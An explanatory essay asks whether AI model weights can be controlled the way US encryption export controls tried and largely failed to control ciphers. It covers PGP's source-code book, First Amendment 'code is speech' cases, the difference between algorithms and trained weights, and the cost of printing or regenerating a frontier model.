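# Are trained AI model weights as impossible to control as encryption algorithms?

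## Ciphers, model weights and the failure of encryption export controls

For about fifty years the United States restricted the export of encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. It lifted most of those restrictions in 2000, by which time free encryption software had spread around the world anyway. People often cite this failure in debates about artificial intelligence (AI). They point out that a trained AI model is also a computer file, and anyone who has it can copy it. They argue that a government that could not stop encryption from spreading abroad should not expect to do better with AI.

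Governments have nonetheless begun trying to control AI models. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered the AI company Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). Whether encryption is a good guide to such cases depends on how similar encryption methods and AI models are, and on what the old export controls did and did not stop.

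### Ciphers and keys

An algorithm is a list of exact steps for turning an input into a result, such as the method of long division. A cipher is an algorithm for scrambling a message and unscrambling it again. Besides the message, it needs a key, which is a secret number or password. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) describes how the sender combines the readable text with the key to produce text that is meaningless to anyone without the right key.

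An eavesdropper who knows the cipher but not the key can try every possible key, so if the cipher has no flaw, the message's security depends on how many possible keys there are. A key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and each further bit doubles the total. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, calculate that a 56-bit key therefore takes 2^16, or about 65,000, times as much work to find as a 40-bit one. For a 128-bit key, the factor over 40 bits is 2^88, a 27-digit number. Yet very strong ciphers, Diffie and Landau remark, seem to cost no more to build or run than weak ones.

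Cryptographers publish their ciphers and keep only the keys secret. Every copy of an encryption product contains the cipher, so if security depended on hiding it, one captured copy would expose every user. A user whose key leaks can pick a new one. Publication also lets outsiders look for mistakes, and a cipher that many experts have attacked without success deserves more trust than one that only its designer has examined.

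### What an AI model consists of

Most of the AI models in dispute are language models, which take in text and produce text. *What policy makers need to know about AI*, by the developer Jeremy Howard (2024), describes the two components of such a model, its program code and its weights. The code for Llama 3, a model from the American company Meta, is fewer than 300 lines long. The weights are a long list of numbers, which the code multiplies with the numbers that represent the user's text. The version of Llama 3 that Howard describes has about 70 billion weights, beginning with 0.0005, 0.0005, 0.0004 and 0.0012. Nobody could guess what the model can do by looking at these numbers, but the same code with random numbers in their place would produce gibberish.

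Training sets the model's weights, which start as random numbers. The computer takes a stretch of text, guesses the next word, compares the guess with the actual word, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the guess better. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers usually then continue training on a smaller set of chosen examples so that the model, say, answers questions instead of just continuing a text. This later stage, called fine-tuning, takes little computation. Howard attributes more than 99% of the total to the first stage. For a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of ability at the time, the first stage costs more than most countries can afford.

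Running a model is separate from training it. Someone has to load the trained weights into a computer's memory, and code then uses them in multiplications for every piece of text that comes in or goes out. Closed and open weights differ in who does this and on whose machines. With closed weights, as with Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT, the developer keeps the file and sells access to a service. Users send and receive text over the internet but never hold the model. With open weights, the developer publishes the file. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) emphasizes in its definition that other people can then run the model on their own machines and adapt it without continuing to depend on a provider.

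Open-weight models are common, and some are large. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, hosted more than two million public ones by 2025, according to Gomes. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, and planned to publish them later that month.

A model's code is fairly similar to a cipher in that both are short and often public. The weights have no real counterpart in encryption. A company that keeps its weights closed treats them as a secret, much as a user treats a key, but a computer can instantly replace a lost key and not a lost set of weights.

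### PGP and the source code printed as a book

After the Second World War the United States classed all encryption equipment as munitions, so exporters needed a State Department licence that named the product and the customer. For ordinary goods with both civilian and military uses, officials considered whether a foreign supplier would make the sale if they refused a licence. Diffie and Landau point out that the munitions law did not allow for this consideration, and officials could refuse a licence even where the buyer would get equivalent equipment elsewhere.

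This caused little trouble while only governments wanted encryption. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie (who later wrote the history with Susan Landau) and Martin Hellman published public-key cryptography, a way for two people who have never met to communicate securely. Papers, books and conferences followed. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, hoped for legal restraints on research and publication, but the committee that studied the question offered it only a scheme for voluntary submission of papers. So the government had lost control of the mathematics well before the 1990s. It still controlled products, and in 1992 it agreed to quickly approve exports of those that used certain ciphers with keys of no more than 40 bits.

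The year before, the American programmer Philip Zimmermann had released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. He had hurried to finish it because a bill before the Senate urged makers of communications systems to give the government access to the readable text. By 1994 PGP relied on ciphers that other people had published. In the *Author's preface to the book* that later contained PGP's source code, Zimmermann (1995) explains that the program used the best algorithms in the open academic literature, the ones that had been through the most peer review.

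PGP soon reached users abroad. The Justice Department investigated Zimmermann for three years over a possible export offence, although, as Kehl and colleagues note, the program had been posted only on US-based sites. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1996.

By then Zimmermann had found a gap in the rules. In 1994 the State Department had told Phil Karn, an engineer, that he could freely export a textbook containing encryption source code, the human-readable form of a program, but not a floppy disk with the same code on it. So MIT Press printed the source code of PGP as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could read easily. Zimmermann thought the government would find it politically awkward to ban the export of a book that anyone could find in a library. (Courts later gave mixed answers on whether source code counts as protected speech.) A message posted from the University of Bremen in September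 1995, *Reconstructing PGP 2.6.1 Sourcecode by Scanning and OCR'ing the MIT-Press Book*, mentions a warning in the foreword that the book might not be exportable, but international distributors were selling it anyway.

Activists repeated the exercise on a larger scale in 1997, with version 5. They carried the source code to Norway in 12 volumes, totalling 6,000 pages, to turn it back into a working program. More than 70 people spent over 1,000 hours on this, or a day or two each, according to the project's own account, reproduced in Financial Cryptography's *Historical copy of PGP 5.0i for sale* (2008). Their work served only to make the foreign copy legal. The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* reported that somebody had put the American electronic version on a server in the Netherlands before the scanning was finished.

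Participants have sometimes overstated the episode's importance. President Clinton ordered encryption moved off the munitions list in November 1996, about seven months before the books appeared. Yet Gene Hoffman, who was a manager at Zimmermann's company and helped get the books out of the country, credits them with the change in *The History of Code is Free Speech* (2020).

### Encryption from other countries

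A more systematic case against the controls came from *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Lance Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), which counted 805 hardware and software encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. At least 167 used ciphers stronger than the ageing American standard, the 56-bit DES. The researchers had bought or downloaded a number of the foreign products over the years and judged their average quality comparable to that of American ones.

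Americans for Computer Privacy, which lobbied Congress for strong encryption, paid for part of this work. A count of products also doesn't measure how many people used them. Hoffman and colleagues summarise a 1996 government study, which found that American software still dominated world markets and that some foreign products might be weaker than advertised. The policy still failed against determined users, because someone with a serious reason to hide messages from the NSA needed only one good product and had many to choose from.

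Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016), in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, repeated the count when officials were again asking for access to encrypted data. They listed 865 products from 55 countries, including 546 from outside the United States, and called these figures lower bounds. They saw no difference in advertised strength between American and foreign products, which regularly used the same published algorithms. Foreign cryptographers designed AES, the current US standard cipher. Projects also proved hard to stop. When the anonymous developers of TrueCrypt, a free disk-encryption program, abandoned it in 2014, others in France, Germany and Tanzania continued to develop its code.

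These cases make it fairly clear why the controls could not contain encryption. A cipher's description is short enough to fit in a journal article, and a competent programmer can write a working program from the article without seeing the original software. Researchers had published the descriptions freely, and no later rule could withdraw them. Competent programmers were available everywhere, and many of them worked for free. Volunteers around the world rewrote PGP so thoroughly that by 1994 very little of Zimmermann's own code remained in it. A Finnish company that correctly implemented a published cipher also got exactly the same strength of encryption as an American company, however late it started.

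### What the controls delayed

The government relaxed the controls in stages. The 1996 transfer put most encryption under the Commerce Department, and in September 1998 the government raised the permitted key length to 56 bits. On 14 January 2000, new rules removed key length as a major criterion and freed most retail products. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* shows that the rules still required a review before sale, reports after export, and licences for strong encryption sold to foreign governments, military organisations and countries of concern.

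Foreign availability was only part of the reason. Online commerce had created customers who insisted on security, and American firms were losing them. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, won half of the European market for internet banking software after it offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in the export versions of American browsers. A bill to lift the controls had 258 sponsors in the House of Representatives, a majority. The armed forces wanted to buy ordinary commercial software with good security built in. A government willing to resist these pressures might have kept the controls for longer, but people who went looking for strong ciphers would still have found them.

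The controls weakened the encryption that most people used, because most people did not seek out anything stronger. Diffie and Landau opposed the policy, yet they judge that it succeeded for forty of the fifty years in which the United States tried to prevent the widespread use of encryption. The typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Producing one version for export and a stronger one for the home market was expensive, and it made it obvious to foreign customers that they were getting the inferior product. Many firms therefore sold the weak version everywhere, so the export rule also lowered security inside the United States. Large companies such as Microsoft did make separate versions, and foreign users of their browsers got 40-bit keys. A personal computer of 1992 could find such a key in about a month.

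Software makers continued to support weak, export-grade keys for well over a decade after export rules stopped requiring them. In 2015 researchers discovered an attack, which they named FREAK, that tricked browsers on Apple and Android devices into using these keys, which an attacker could by then break in hours.

According to Diffie and Landau, the most visible cause of the policy's collapse was the internet, which created a demand for encryption that the government could not ignore and made the movement of information harder to control. One of the subtler causes they cite was a change in who made software. The rules were designed for finished, packaged products from manufacturers that officials could identify and hold to account, such as Microsoft and Lotus, which both had foreign sales to lose. In the second half of the 1990s, more and more software came instead from loose groups of volunteers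 in several countries who posted source code on the web.

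## The argument that mathematics cannot be banned

Encryption escaped the export controls largely because anyone could read a cipher's description and write the program again. Many opponents of AI regulation expect the same of model weights, on the ground that weights are mathematics too. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. A model's weights are mathematics.
2. Anyone can copy mathematics at no cost, rediscover it without help, and express it as speech.
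3. No government can control a thing that people can copy, rediscover and express in this way.
4. So no government can control weights.

The conclusion follows if all three premises are true and "mathematics" means the same thing throughout. But premise 2 combines several claims. A person needs access to something to copy it, but not to rediscover it. This distinction did not matter for published ciphers, which anyone could copy. Whether people have a legal right to publish something is also largely separate from how easily they could do so without being caught or punished. People who invoke the argument rely on different parts of premise 2, and some are defending a different claim altogether.

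### What proponents have claimed

The best-known version comes from Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who co-created the first widely used web browser. In March 2024 he tweeted that "Restricting AI means restricting math, software, and chips". Fortune (2024) later reported a reply from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who objected that one can call anything mathematics, including the brain, since neurons do sums too. Andreessen's list includes chips, whose export the United States was already restricting, so the tweet makes more sense as a complaint about how much regulation would cover than as a claim that regulation is impossible.

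Andreessen has also told a more dramatic story about meetings with Biden administration officials in May 2024. Fortune reported the version he and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, gave that July. They said they had warned the officials that regulating AI as a technology, rather than its applications, might lead to a ban on some kinds of higher mathematics. The reply, which they described as verbatim, was that the government had classified whole areas of physics in the nuclear era and that the research had vanished.

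In December he told the story again to the journalist Bari Weiss, in The Free Press podcast episode *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. This time he said that when he told the officials they could not lock AI down because its maths was "being taught everywhere", they answered that they could classify the maths too. According to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024), the meetings were a large part of why he endorsed Donald Trump. In another interview, quoted by Mind Matters, he recalled asking how anyone could ban open-source AI when it was "just math and code on the internet".

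All of these accounts come from Andreessen's side, and each words the official reply differently. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has contested the story, according to the headline of TechCrunch's *Sam Altman disputes Marc Andreessen’s description of AI meetings with Biden administration*. Even if the story is accurate, it concerns university mathematics and code on the internet, which were already public. A student who has learned all the mathematics behind a frontier model still does not have its weights. A government would not need to classify any mathematics to keep a company's weights private.

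Despite its title, Jeremy Howard's *Politicians can't change math* (2024) makes a much more careful claim. Howard was objecting to SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed. By his account, the bill would have required developers to give assurance, under penalty of perjury, that a model had no hazardous capability even after someone had changed up to a quarter of its weights. Changing fewer than 0.1% of the weights can transform a model's behaviour. A developer who has published the weights cannot stop anyone from doing this, so no developer could honestly give that assurance for an open-weight model. Howard compares the demand to making microwave manufacturers responsible for ovens that customers have rebuilt. The manufacturers would then stop selling ovens, and people would have to take their food to a microwaving service.

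Howard argues that nobody can guarantee the safety of a model that others can modify. He takes for granted that developers can withhold weights, because he fears a world in which people can use AI only through the services of companies like OpenAI. He also accepts that governments can regulate those services and punish harmful uses. A reader could agree with his mathematical point and still conclude that the most dangerous models should stay closed.

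His description of the bill is more open to dispute. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, by several legal scholars who disagreed about whether the bill was good policy, describes a looser standard. A developer had to reasonably exclude extreme hazards, such as help with biological weapons that could cause mass casualties, or, failing that, take precautions against misuse. The scholars thought a developer probably could not take those precautions after publishing the weights, but a developer who could certify the model as safe could still publish them.

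Alec Muffett, a security engineer, argues that guarding weights is futile. His *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless* responds to a report that advised AI companies to keep few copies of their weights, let fewer employees reach them and watch for disloyal insiders. He calls this "great infosec policy" but useless for something as big as frontier weights. His main evidence is the history of Unix, an operating system that belonged to the telephone company AT&T. Universities received its source code under strict legal terms, but people largely ignored them, and enthusiasts passed copies around. Around 1995 a free system called Linux became a credible replacement, and most commercial versions of Unix died out.

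This history supports a narrower conclusion than Muffett's. By his own account, Unix was finished by the arrival of a free equivalent some twenty years after the restrictions began, not by the copies that circulated in the meantime. Volunteers could write that equivalent, Linux, on ordinary computers. If nobody could afford to build the equivalent of a frontier model, we could learn little from the Unix precedent. Muffett also mentions pirated music and films, but publishers had sold those recordings to millions of people before anyone copied them, whereas a company with closed weights gives its customers no copy. He thinks that whoever gives the most away and innovates fastest will win the competition, and that companies which rely on regulation to protect their lead will lose it.

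The argument returned in 2026, after the US government restricted access to Anthropic's most advanced models. Andreessen's complaint had been about Biden, but Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* noted that Trump's administration had now shut models down. guillermopower's Substack essay *You Cannot Ban Math, Software, or Physics* groups the restriction with encryption backdoors and software meant to stop 3D printers from making guns. Its main evidence is that sixteen days after the order, the Chinese company Zhipu reported a model that came close to Anthropic's at finding security flaws. guillermopower argues that the order took the capability away from law-abiding defenders and did nothing about attackers.

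Zhipu's result is a serious objection to the order, but it doesn't show that mathematics is uncontrollable. Zhipu used a large staff and many chips to build its rival model, so its success doesn't mean that anyone could do the same. The work also took longer than sixteen days, since Zhipu must have started well before the order. The order may have been flawed, but Anthropic obeyed it immediately, so the government had the power to enforce it.

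### Three meanings of "can't"

When people say that a government can't control AI models, they may mean that a control would be unenforceable, unlawful, or self-defeating. A rule is unenforceable if so many people can break it undetected, or from beyond the government's reach, that it makes little difference. An unlawful rule might work well, but a court would strike it down. A self-defeating rule is workable and legal but leaves the government worse off by its own standards, for example because foreign competitors take the market.

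The encryption controls faced all three of these problems, which may be why people seldom separate them. The government could not reach copies of PGP on foreign servers, and the licensing rules were challenged in court on free-speech grounds. Netscape, the browser company that Andreessen co-founded, obeyed the limit on key length by shipping a weaker version abroad, and American firms lost customers because of the limit. Controls on AI models could easily face one of these problems without the others.

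Gomes combines two of them, writing that nobody can meaningfully control weights after publication and that free-speech law stands in the way of restrictions. The first claim applies only to weights that are already public. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, agrees that developers lose control at publication but holds that export controls can still work if they apply at the right chokepoints.

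The self-defeating version of the argument has the most powerful backers. In July 2026, when the Trump administration was considering limits on open-weight models, the chip maker Nvidia organised an open letter against them. The letter, as posted by Microsoft (2026), argues that American leadership will depend less on any one frontier model than on a strong open ecosystem that reaches every sector. *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google signed some days late and that Anthropic did not sign. Nvidia has a commercial stake because it sells chips to people who run open models, though that doesn't make the letter wrong. The letter would be pointless if a ban were impossible to enforce, because a ban that nobody obeyed could do little damage to the ecosystem.

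### Source code as speech

The claim that controls would be unlawful rests on the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech. The First Amendment doesn't bind other governments or give anyone a right to weights that a company keeps closed. It could matter a great deal to a developer who wants to publish weights but is forbidden by law to do so.

Three appeals court cases from around 2000 supply most of the precedent. The first began when the State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, publish the source code for Snuffle, a cipher he had designed, or the paper describing it. He sued. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) recounts what followed. The trial judge held that code was speech, including object code, the ones and zeros into which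 a computer converts source code before running it. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, also ruled for Bernstein, but only on source code. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. It rejected the government's argument that it was regulating what the code did and not what it expressed.

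The Ninth Circuit withdrew the ruling to rehear the case with more judges, but the government settled with Bernstein before they could decide. The opinion therefore binds no court, including those in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) went further in principle. A professor wanted to post encryption code on his website to show how computers work. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, and compared it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. It added that judges should consider what code does when deciding how much regulation to allow. They should apply intermediate scrutiny, which upholds a law if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and burdens speech no more than necessary. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the export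 rules met that test.

In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the defendant had posted a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The Second Circuit agreed that code that programmers share with each other can be speech, but upheld the ban on distributing the program because the ban targeted its ability to make a computer unlock discs.

The slogan "code is speech" comes from these cases, but they gave publishers of code much less protection than it implies. None of them produced an appeals court ruling that struck down a restriction on code and stayed in force. Rozenshtein reads *Bernstein* as establishing only that something can be speech even though it is code.

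### Whether weights are speech

The Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla led a comment to the US government that cited the source-code cases to warn that export controls on published weights might be unconstitutional. Rozenshtein, a law professor, replies that people write source code partly for other people to read, whereas weights serve almost entirely to make a machine run. Anyone with a little training can follow a short Python program, but even an expert learns nothing from looking at a list of weights without running the model or analysing it with special tools.

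He anticipates the reply that weights must be expressive because researchers learn about models from them. Borrowing an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, he answers that letting someone take apart a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that does not make padlocks speech. Everything conveys information about itself, so if that were enough, the First Amendment would cover all conduct.

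The legal scholars writing about SB 1047 add that no person writes the weights, since training produces them. They argue that even if a court found something expressive in weights, a safety rule would probably survive because it would restrict them for what they enable. Courts have repeatedly upheld such restrictions on source code, which is far more expressive. The scholars accept that some laws would fail, such as a ban on AI systems that criticise the government, or a certification scheme whose officials rejected every application without reading it.

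Defenders of open models have replied in several ways. Muffett's post *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, named after the Rozenshtein article it answers, responded "Poppycock" and predicted that people would be printing weights on T-shirts by 2026. If a shirt held a thousand numbers, the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 would need 70 million shirts. Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) maintains that the First Amendment limits the government's power over both the publication and the use of open models. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) relies on the public's right to receive information and on the editorial choices that developers make in training. Another article in Lawfare argues that there is a case for applying strict scrutiny, a test that few laws survive, to the regulation of language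 models because they are models of pure speech, though it concedes that this is contestable.

The appeal to users' rights is probably the strongest of these replies, because Rozenshtein partly accepts it. He notes that a government could not ban the sale of a video game, even though the game's object code is not itself protected, and that a limit on sharing weights might likewise infringe the rights of people who want to use a model. He answers that most people use models through a service and do not need the weights. That answer is weaker for someone whose preferred model is available only as a download.

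A recent appeals court ruling comes close to Rozenshtein's approach. Defense Distributed publishes files for 3D-printing guns, and New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to residents who are not licensed or registered gun manufacturers. Writing for the Third Circuit in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Krause (2026) held that the First Amendment can cover code, but not purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use or intent. Judges have to consider what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, and what the code communicates, if anything. Krause rejected the comparison of code to musical scores in *Junger* because a score has no purely functional use. The company lost because its complaint gave too little detail about its files for the court to apply this test, so the court never decided whether the files were speech.

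Weights that a developer publishes mainly for people to run would probably do badly under the Third Circuit's test. A researcher who shares weights so that colleagues can study them would have a better case. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the ruling offers technology companies some encouragement because it confirmed that expressive code can qualify for protection. The dispute has since reached the Supreme Court, which in September ordered New Jersey to respond, according to Edwards's *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* (2026). The order does not mean that the Court will hear the case.

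The law is therefore unsettled, and commentators disagree about where it is heading. In *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) thinks that the Supreme Court's rulings have left the federal government only a "narrow path" to regulating open-weight models. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech and proposes including First Amendment protections in any licensing scheme regardless. Such a scheme would be more likely to survive if a court later decided that weights are speech. The question already matters in practice because the Trump administration has what Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls a de facto licensing system. As of October, the administration had not published the rules.

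Even a clear ruling would settle only what American governments may do to people who want to share weights. The rest of the argument depends on matters of fact, including whether a file of weights is mathematics in the same sense as a cipher. It also depends on whether people without a copy can build an equally capable model, given what that costs, how fast the cost is falling, and how much they can learn from a stronger model's answers. Finally, it matters whether developers can keep their weights from being copied, and whether any control still has an effect once a copy is public.

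## Whether a file of numbers is mathematics

The slogan that nobody can ban mathematics applies to AI models only if their weights are mathematics. The best reason to think they are comes from Howard, who argues that weights are only numbers that "just… sit there" until someone runs them, so publishing them does no direct harm. Howard wants the law to regulate the systems people build with a model, but not the publication of its weights.

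But every computer file is a number too. Computers store files as bits, and anyone can read a string of bits as one long number in base 2. A one-gigabyte film is a number with about 2.4 billion decimal digits, and a hospital's patient records and a password are numbers as well. All three also do nothing until someone plays, reads or types them. Yet copyright law restricts who may distribute the film, privacy law restricts who may disclose the records, and the password's owner keeps it secret.

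The law can do this without forbidding any number, because it applies to what people do with a file and how they got it. A reader's comment on *AACS Plays Whack-a-Mole with Extracted Key* (2007), a Princeton CITP blog post about a leaked number, gives the example of copyright. A string of characters identical to an existing one is a copy if someone copied it, but not if they came up with it independently.

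If "mathematics" means anything made of numbers, weights are mathematics, but people control mathematics in that sense every day. The argument works only if "mathematics" is limited to things that are impossible to keep from people, and weights are among them.

### Theorems, algorithms, results and secrets

People use the word "mathematics" for at least four things. They differ in how someone without a copy could get one.

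A theorem is a statement with a proof, such as that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and anyone with enough skill can prove it again. People can learn an algorithm, such as a cipher, from a description. They may know how to produce the result of a long computation without having the result. For example, textbooks give formulas for pi, but anyone who wants its first trillion digits has to run one of them for a long time or copy the digits from someone who has them. A secret chosen at random can't be derived from anything else, so an outsider can only guess it.

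| Item | Kind of thing | How someone without a copy could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Cipher | Algorithm | Write it from the published description |
| Cipher key | Random secret | Guess |
| Transformer architecture (the network design behind most language models) | Algorithm | Write it from the published description |
| Training recipe | Algorithm, plus a choice of data | Read it if it is public, or find one by experiment |
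| Weights | Result of a long computation | Collect data and repeat the computation |

The counterpart of a cipher is therefore the architecture and training recipe, not the weights. Researchers have published the transformer and many recipes, and a competent team can turn the papers into working code. A government that tried to suppress the transformer today would probably do no better than the NSA did with public-key cryptography.

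The match between cipher and recipe isn't perfect. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their source code private, as Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma note in *Untangling AI Openness*, so parts of the best recipes are secret, though they are hard to protect because an employee can remember the main ideas and take them to a new job. A recipe is also less useful than a cipher, because a team that has written one out must still pay to train the model, whereas a programmer can start encrypting messages as soon as the cipher is written out.

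Weights also differ from the digits of pi, which are the same for everyone. Training starts from random numbers, so two runs of the same recipe normally produce different files. A rival who wants an equally capable model doesn't need to match either file, since any of an enormous number of files would work. An outsider can therefore find a substitute for closed weights, but not for the key to an encrypted message. Finding that substitute takes a long computation, which a cipher never requires.

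### The shortest description of a file

A file's description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million digits of pi have a short description, because a program of a few lines can calculate them. A million rolls of a ten-sided die almost certainly have no short description. Most possible files are like the die rolls, because there are 2^n files of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs that are more than ten bits shorter. So fewer than one file in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

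RSA, a public-key cipher from 1977, can be described briefly. A user picks two primes, say 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, along with an exponent, 3. To send her the number 4, someone raises it to the third power, which gives 64, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 31. The user has calculated a private exponent, 7, from the two primes. She raises 31 to the seventh power, keeps the remainder after dividing by 33, and gets 4 back. Real keys use much larger primes, but the steps are the same.

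In 1995 Adam Back, a British cryptographer, condensed these steps into three lines of the programming language Perl and used them as his email signature. Software Heritage, an archive of source code, says activists also put the lines on T-shirts, partly to ask whether a traveller wearing one could legally board a plane. Cook writes in *RSA munitions T-shirt* that the shirt itself counted as a munition. In *Please use this sig*, Back made the narrower claim that the government had told Peter Junger, the professor in *Junger v. Daley*, that exporting the program in electronic form was illegal.

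Three lines make encryption look a little simpler than it is. Back's program passes the arithmetic to a calculator that comes with Unix, and Cook points out that it performs only the textbook version of RSA, without later refinements. TweetNaCl is a fairer example. It is a full library of modern, high-security encryption functions, and Bernstein, van Gastel and colleagues (2015), in *TweetNaCl*, fitted it into 100 tweets, or one printed sheet of A4. (This is the same Bernstein who sued the State Department over Snuffle.)

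No known description of a frontier model's weights is nearly as short. One might exist, since no general method can calculate the length of a file's shortest description. But apart from listing the weights, the only known way to specify them is to supply the training code, the random starting numbers and all the data, and then run the computation. Description length doesn't count a program's running time, which is a large part of the expense of producing weights.

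Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows the gap between a description of how a model was trained and the model itself. The technical report covers the architecture, data and training in 47 pages, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* adds that Moonshot published the weights, the code and its method of collecting training data, but not the data itself. A team with enough chips could use the report to build a similar model from its own data, but could not regenerate K3.

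### Printing a frontier model

PGP's source code left the United States legally as a book. MIT Press' *PGP source code and internals* (1995) has 907 numbered pages. A similar book of Kimi K3 would have to contain 2.8 trillion weights, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page on Hugging Face gives their format as 4 bits each. Four bits correspond to exactly one hexadecimal character, which is a digit from 0 to 9 or a letter from A to F. The printout therefore needs 2.8 trillion characters. At 5,000 characters a page, that makes:

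2,800,000,000,000 ÷ 5,000 = 560,000,000 pages

Printed out, K3's weights would fill more than 600,000 volumes the size of the PGP book. Printed on both sides of ordinary paper, the pages would make a stack about 28 kilometres high. At the pace of the volunteers who scanned PGP 5, scanning them would take about 47,000 people a year of full-time work.

The real files are slightly larger than this sum. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives their size as 1.56 terabytes, which would fill 624 million pages. Rounding the weights more coarsely shortens the book but discards information. One compressed version is named *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*. At 2.5 bits a weight, the book would still run to about 350 million pages.

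So nobody will export a frontier model as a book, and the legal gap Zimmermann found is of little use to anyone who wants to publish one. But the model's length is an obstacle only to someone who has to scan or type it. People who are free to send files can fit all of K3 on a two-terabyte disk, or transfer it over a one-gigabit connection in about three and a half hours.

### Short numbers that spread and short numbers that stayed secret

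DeCSS, the DVD-unlocking program at issue in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, is a favourite example of a number the law could not suppress. Its shortest versions can be typed in fewer than 600 keystrokes. After the film industry sued even the makers of a T-shirt with the code on it, the mathematician Phil Carmody protested by turning the program into a prime number. He told Vice that source code is pure information and so "cannot intrinsically be illegal".

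PrimePages' *illegal prime* explains how Carmody did it. He compressed the source code with gzip, a standard tool for making files smaller, and read the compressed file as a number, k. Multiplying k by 256² adds two bytes of zeros to the end of the file. Gzip ignores anything there, so he could change those bytes without damaging the program. Setting them to 2083 gave a prime, k × 256² + 2083. It has 1,401 digits, according to PrimePages, and anyone who writes it in base 16 gets the compressed program back.

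Finding such a prime took little luck, because about one in 3,200 numbers of that size is prime, so roughly 20 of the 65,536 values that fit in two bytes should work. The same trick could in principle turn a film or a medical record into a prime, which is a good reason not to attach any legal importance to it. The court's order in the DeCSS litigation, as quoted by the legal news service Out-Law, covered any "program, file or device" that could unscramble DVDs. Someone who passes the prime around so that others can unpack DeCSS is distributing such a file, whatever its other properties. Copies of DeCSS nevertheless remained easy to find after the order.

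An even shorter number spread in 2007. AACS was the copy protection on HD-DVD and Blu-ray discs, and one 128-bit key, together with suitable software, unlocked most existing discs. According to EDUCAUSE Review, a hacker worked out the key and posted it in mid-February, and it attracted little attention for some weeks. The body that licensed AACS then sent websites letters demanding that they remove the key, and thousands of people responded by posting it again. The civil liberties group EFF, which had represented the defendant in the DeCSS case, said the key appeared on hundreds of thousands of sites. In its letters, the licensing body accused the sites of trafficking in a tool for breaking copy protection. EFF explained that the body did not claim to own the number.

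Princeton CITP thought the letters were hopeless because the film industry couldn't stop people from sharing films of more than a gigabyte, so it had no chance with a 16-byte key. The films' large size had not protected them, and companies had sold both the films and the key to the public. A disc player must be able to unlock discs, so anyone who owned one had, in some form, what was needed to find the key. Changing the key worked better than sending letters, and studios were already shipping discs that the old key could not unlock. But discs already sold remained exposed, and within weeks hackers had published other keys.

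Meanwhile, people were keeping other numbers of the same length secret. A 128-bit key for an ordinary cipher is as easy to copy as the AACS key, but only the people who use it have it, and nobody else can realistically find it. A computer that tested a trillion keys a second would need about 10^19 years to try them all.

The private half of an RSA key is a more awkward case for the slogan, because it follows from public information by pure mathematics. In the small example above, anyone who notices that 33 is 3 × 11 can calculate the private exponent. For keys in common use, with primes of about 300 digits, the same deduction takes more computation than anyone is known to have managed, and only this difficulty keeps the private key secret. That protection can weaken over time, as it did for the short, export-grade RSA keys that the FREAK attack exploited.

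An AI model can also be short enough to print. One with 4.5 million 4-bit weights would fit in the 907 pages of the PGP book. Most models of that size would be nearly impossible to control, but mainly because anyone with a decent laptop could train another. If a hospital had trained the model on patient records that no outsider could see, it would be just as easy to print, but nobody without a copy could rebuild it, and the hospital could guard it as it guards the records.

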